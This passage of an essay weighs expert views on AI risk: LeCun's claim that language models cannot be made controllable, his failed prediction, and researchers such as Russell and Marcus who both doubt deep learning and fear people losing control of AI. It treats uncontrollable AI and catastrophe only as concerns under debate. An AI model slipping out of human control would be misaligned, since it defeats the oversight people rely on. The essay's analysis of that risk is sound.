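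But part of LeCun's confidence depends on language models being a dead end. In 2023 he argued that they can't be made controllable, and he expects the systems that replace them to have limits on their behaviour built in. If companies reach human-level AI with language models instead, it won't have those limits, and by his own account people won't be able to control it. He also expects development to be gradual enough for people to correct problems along the way. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on one test suggests that there may be less time than he assumes, though it doesn't refute his view.

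His failed prediction about the table also gives us some reason to doubt his judgment more generally, because he was certain about a question at the centre of his own expertise and was proved wrong within about a year. We should therefore be less willing to accept his estimate of under 1% on his word alone, but his error is no reason to accept Yampolskiy's 99%.

Doubt about deep learning can go with greater concern about AI. Stuart Russell has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI and, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, has also criticised the vast sums companies spend on scaling. Marcus signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Michael and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern among the language researchers. Those who thought research on explaining how models work was on the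 wrong track also tended to think it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. Someone who thinks that nobody understands these systems, and that companies will use them anyway, has a reason both to doubt deep learning and to worry about AI.
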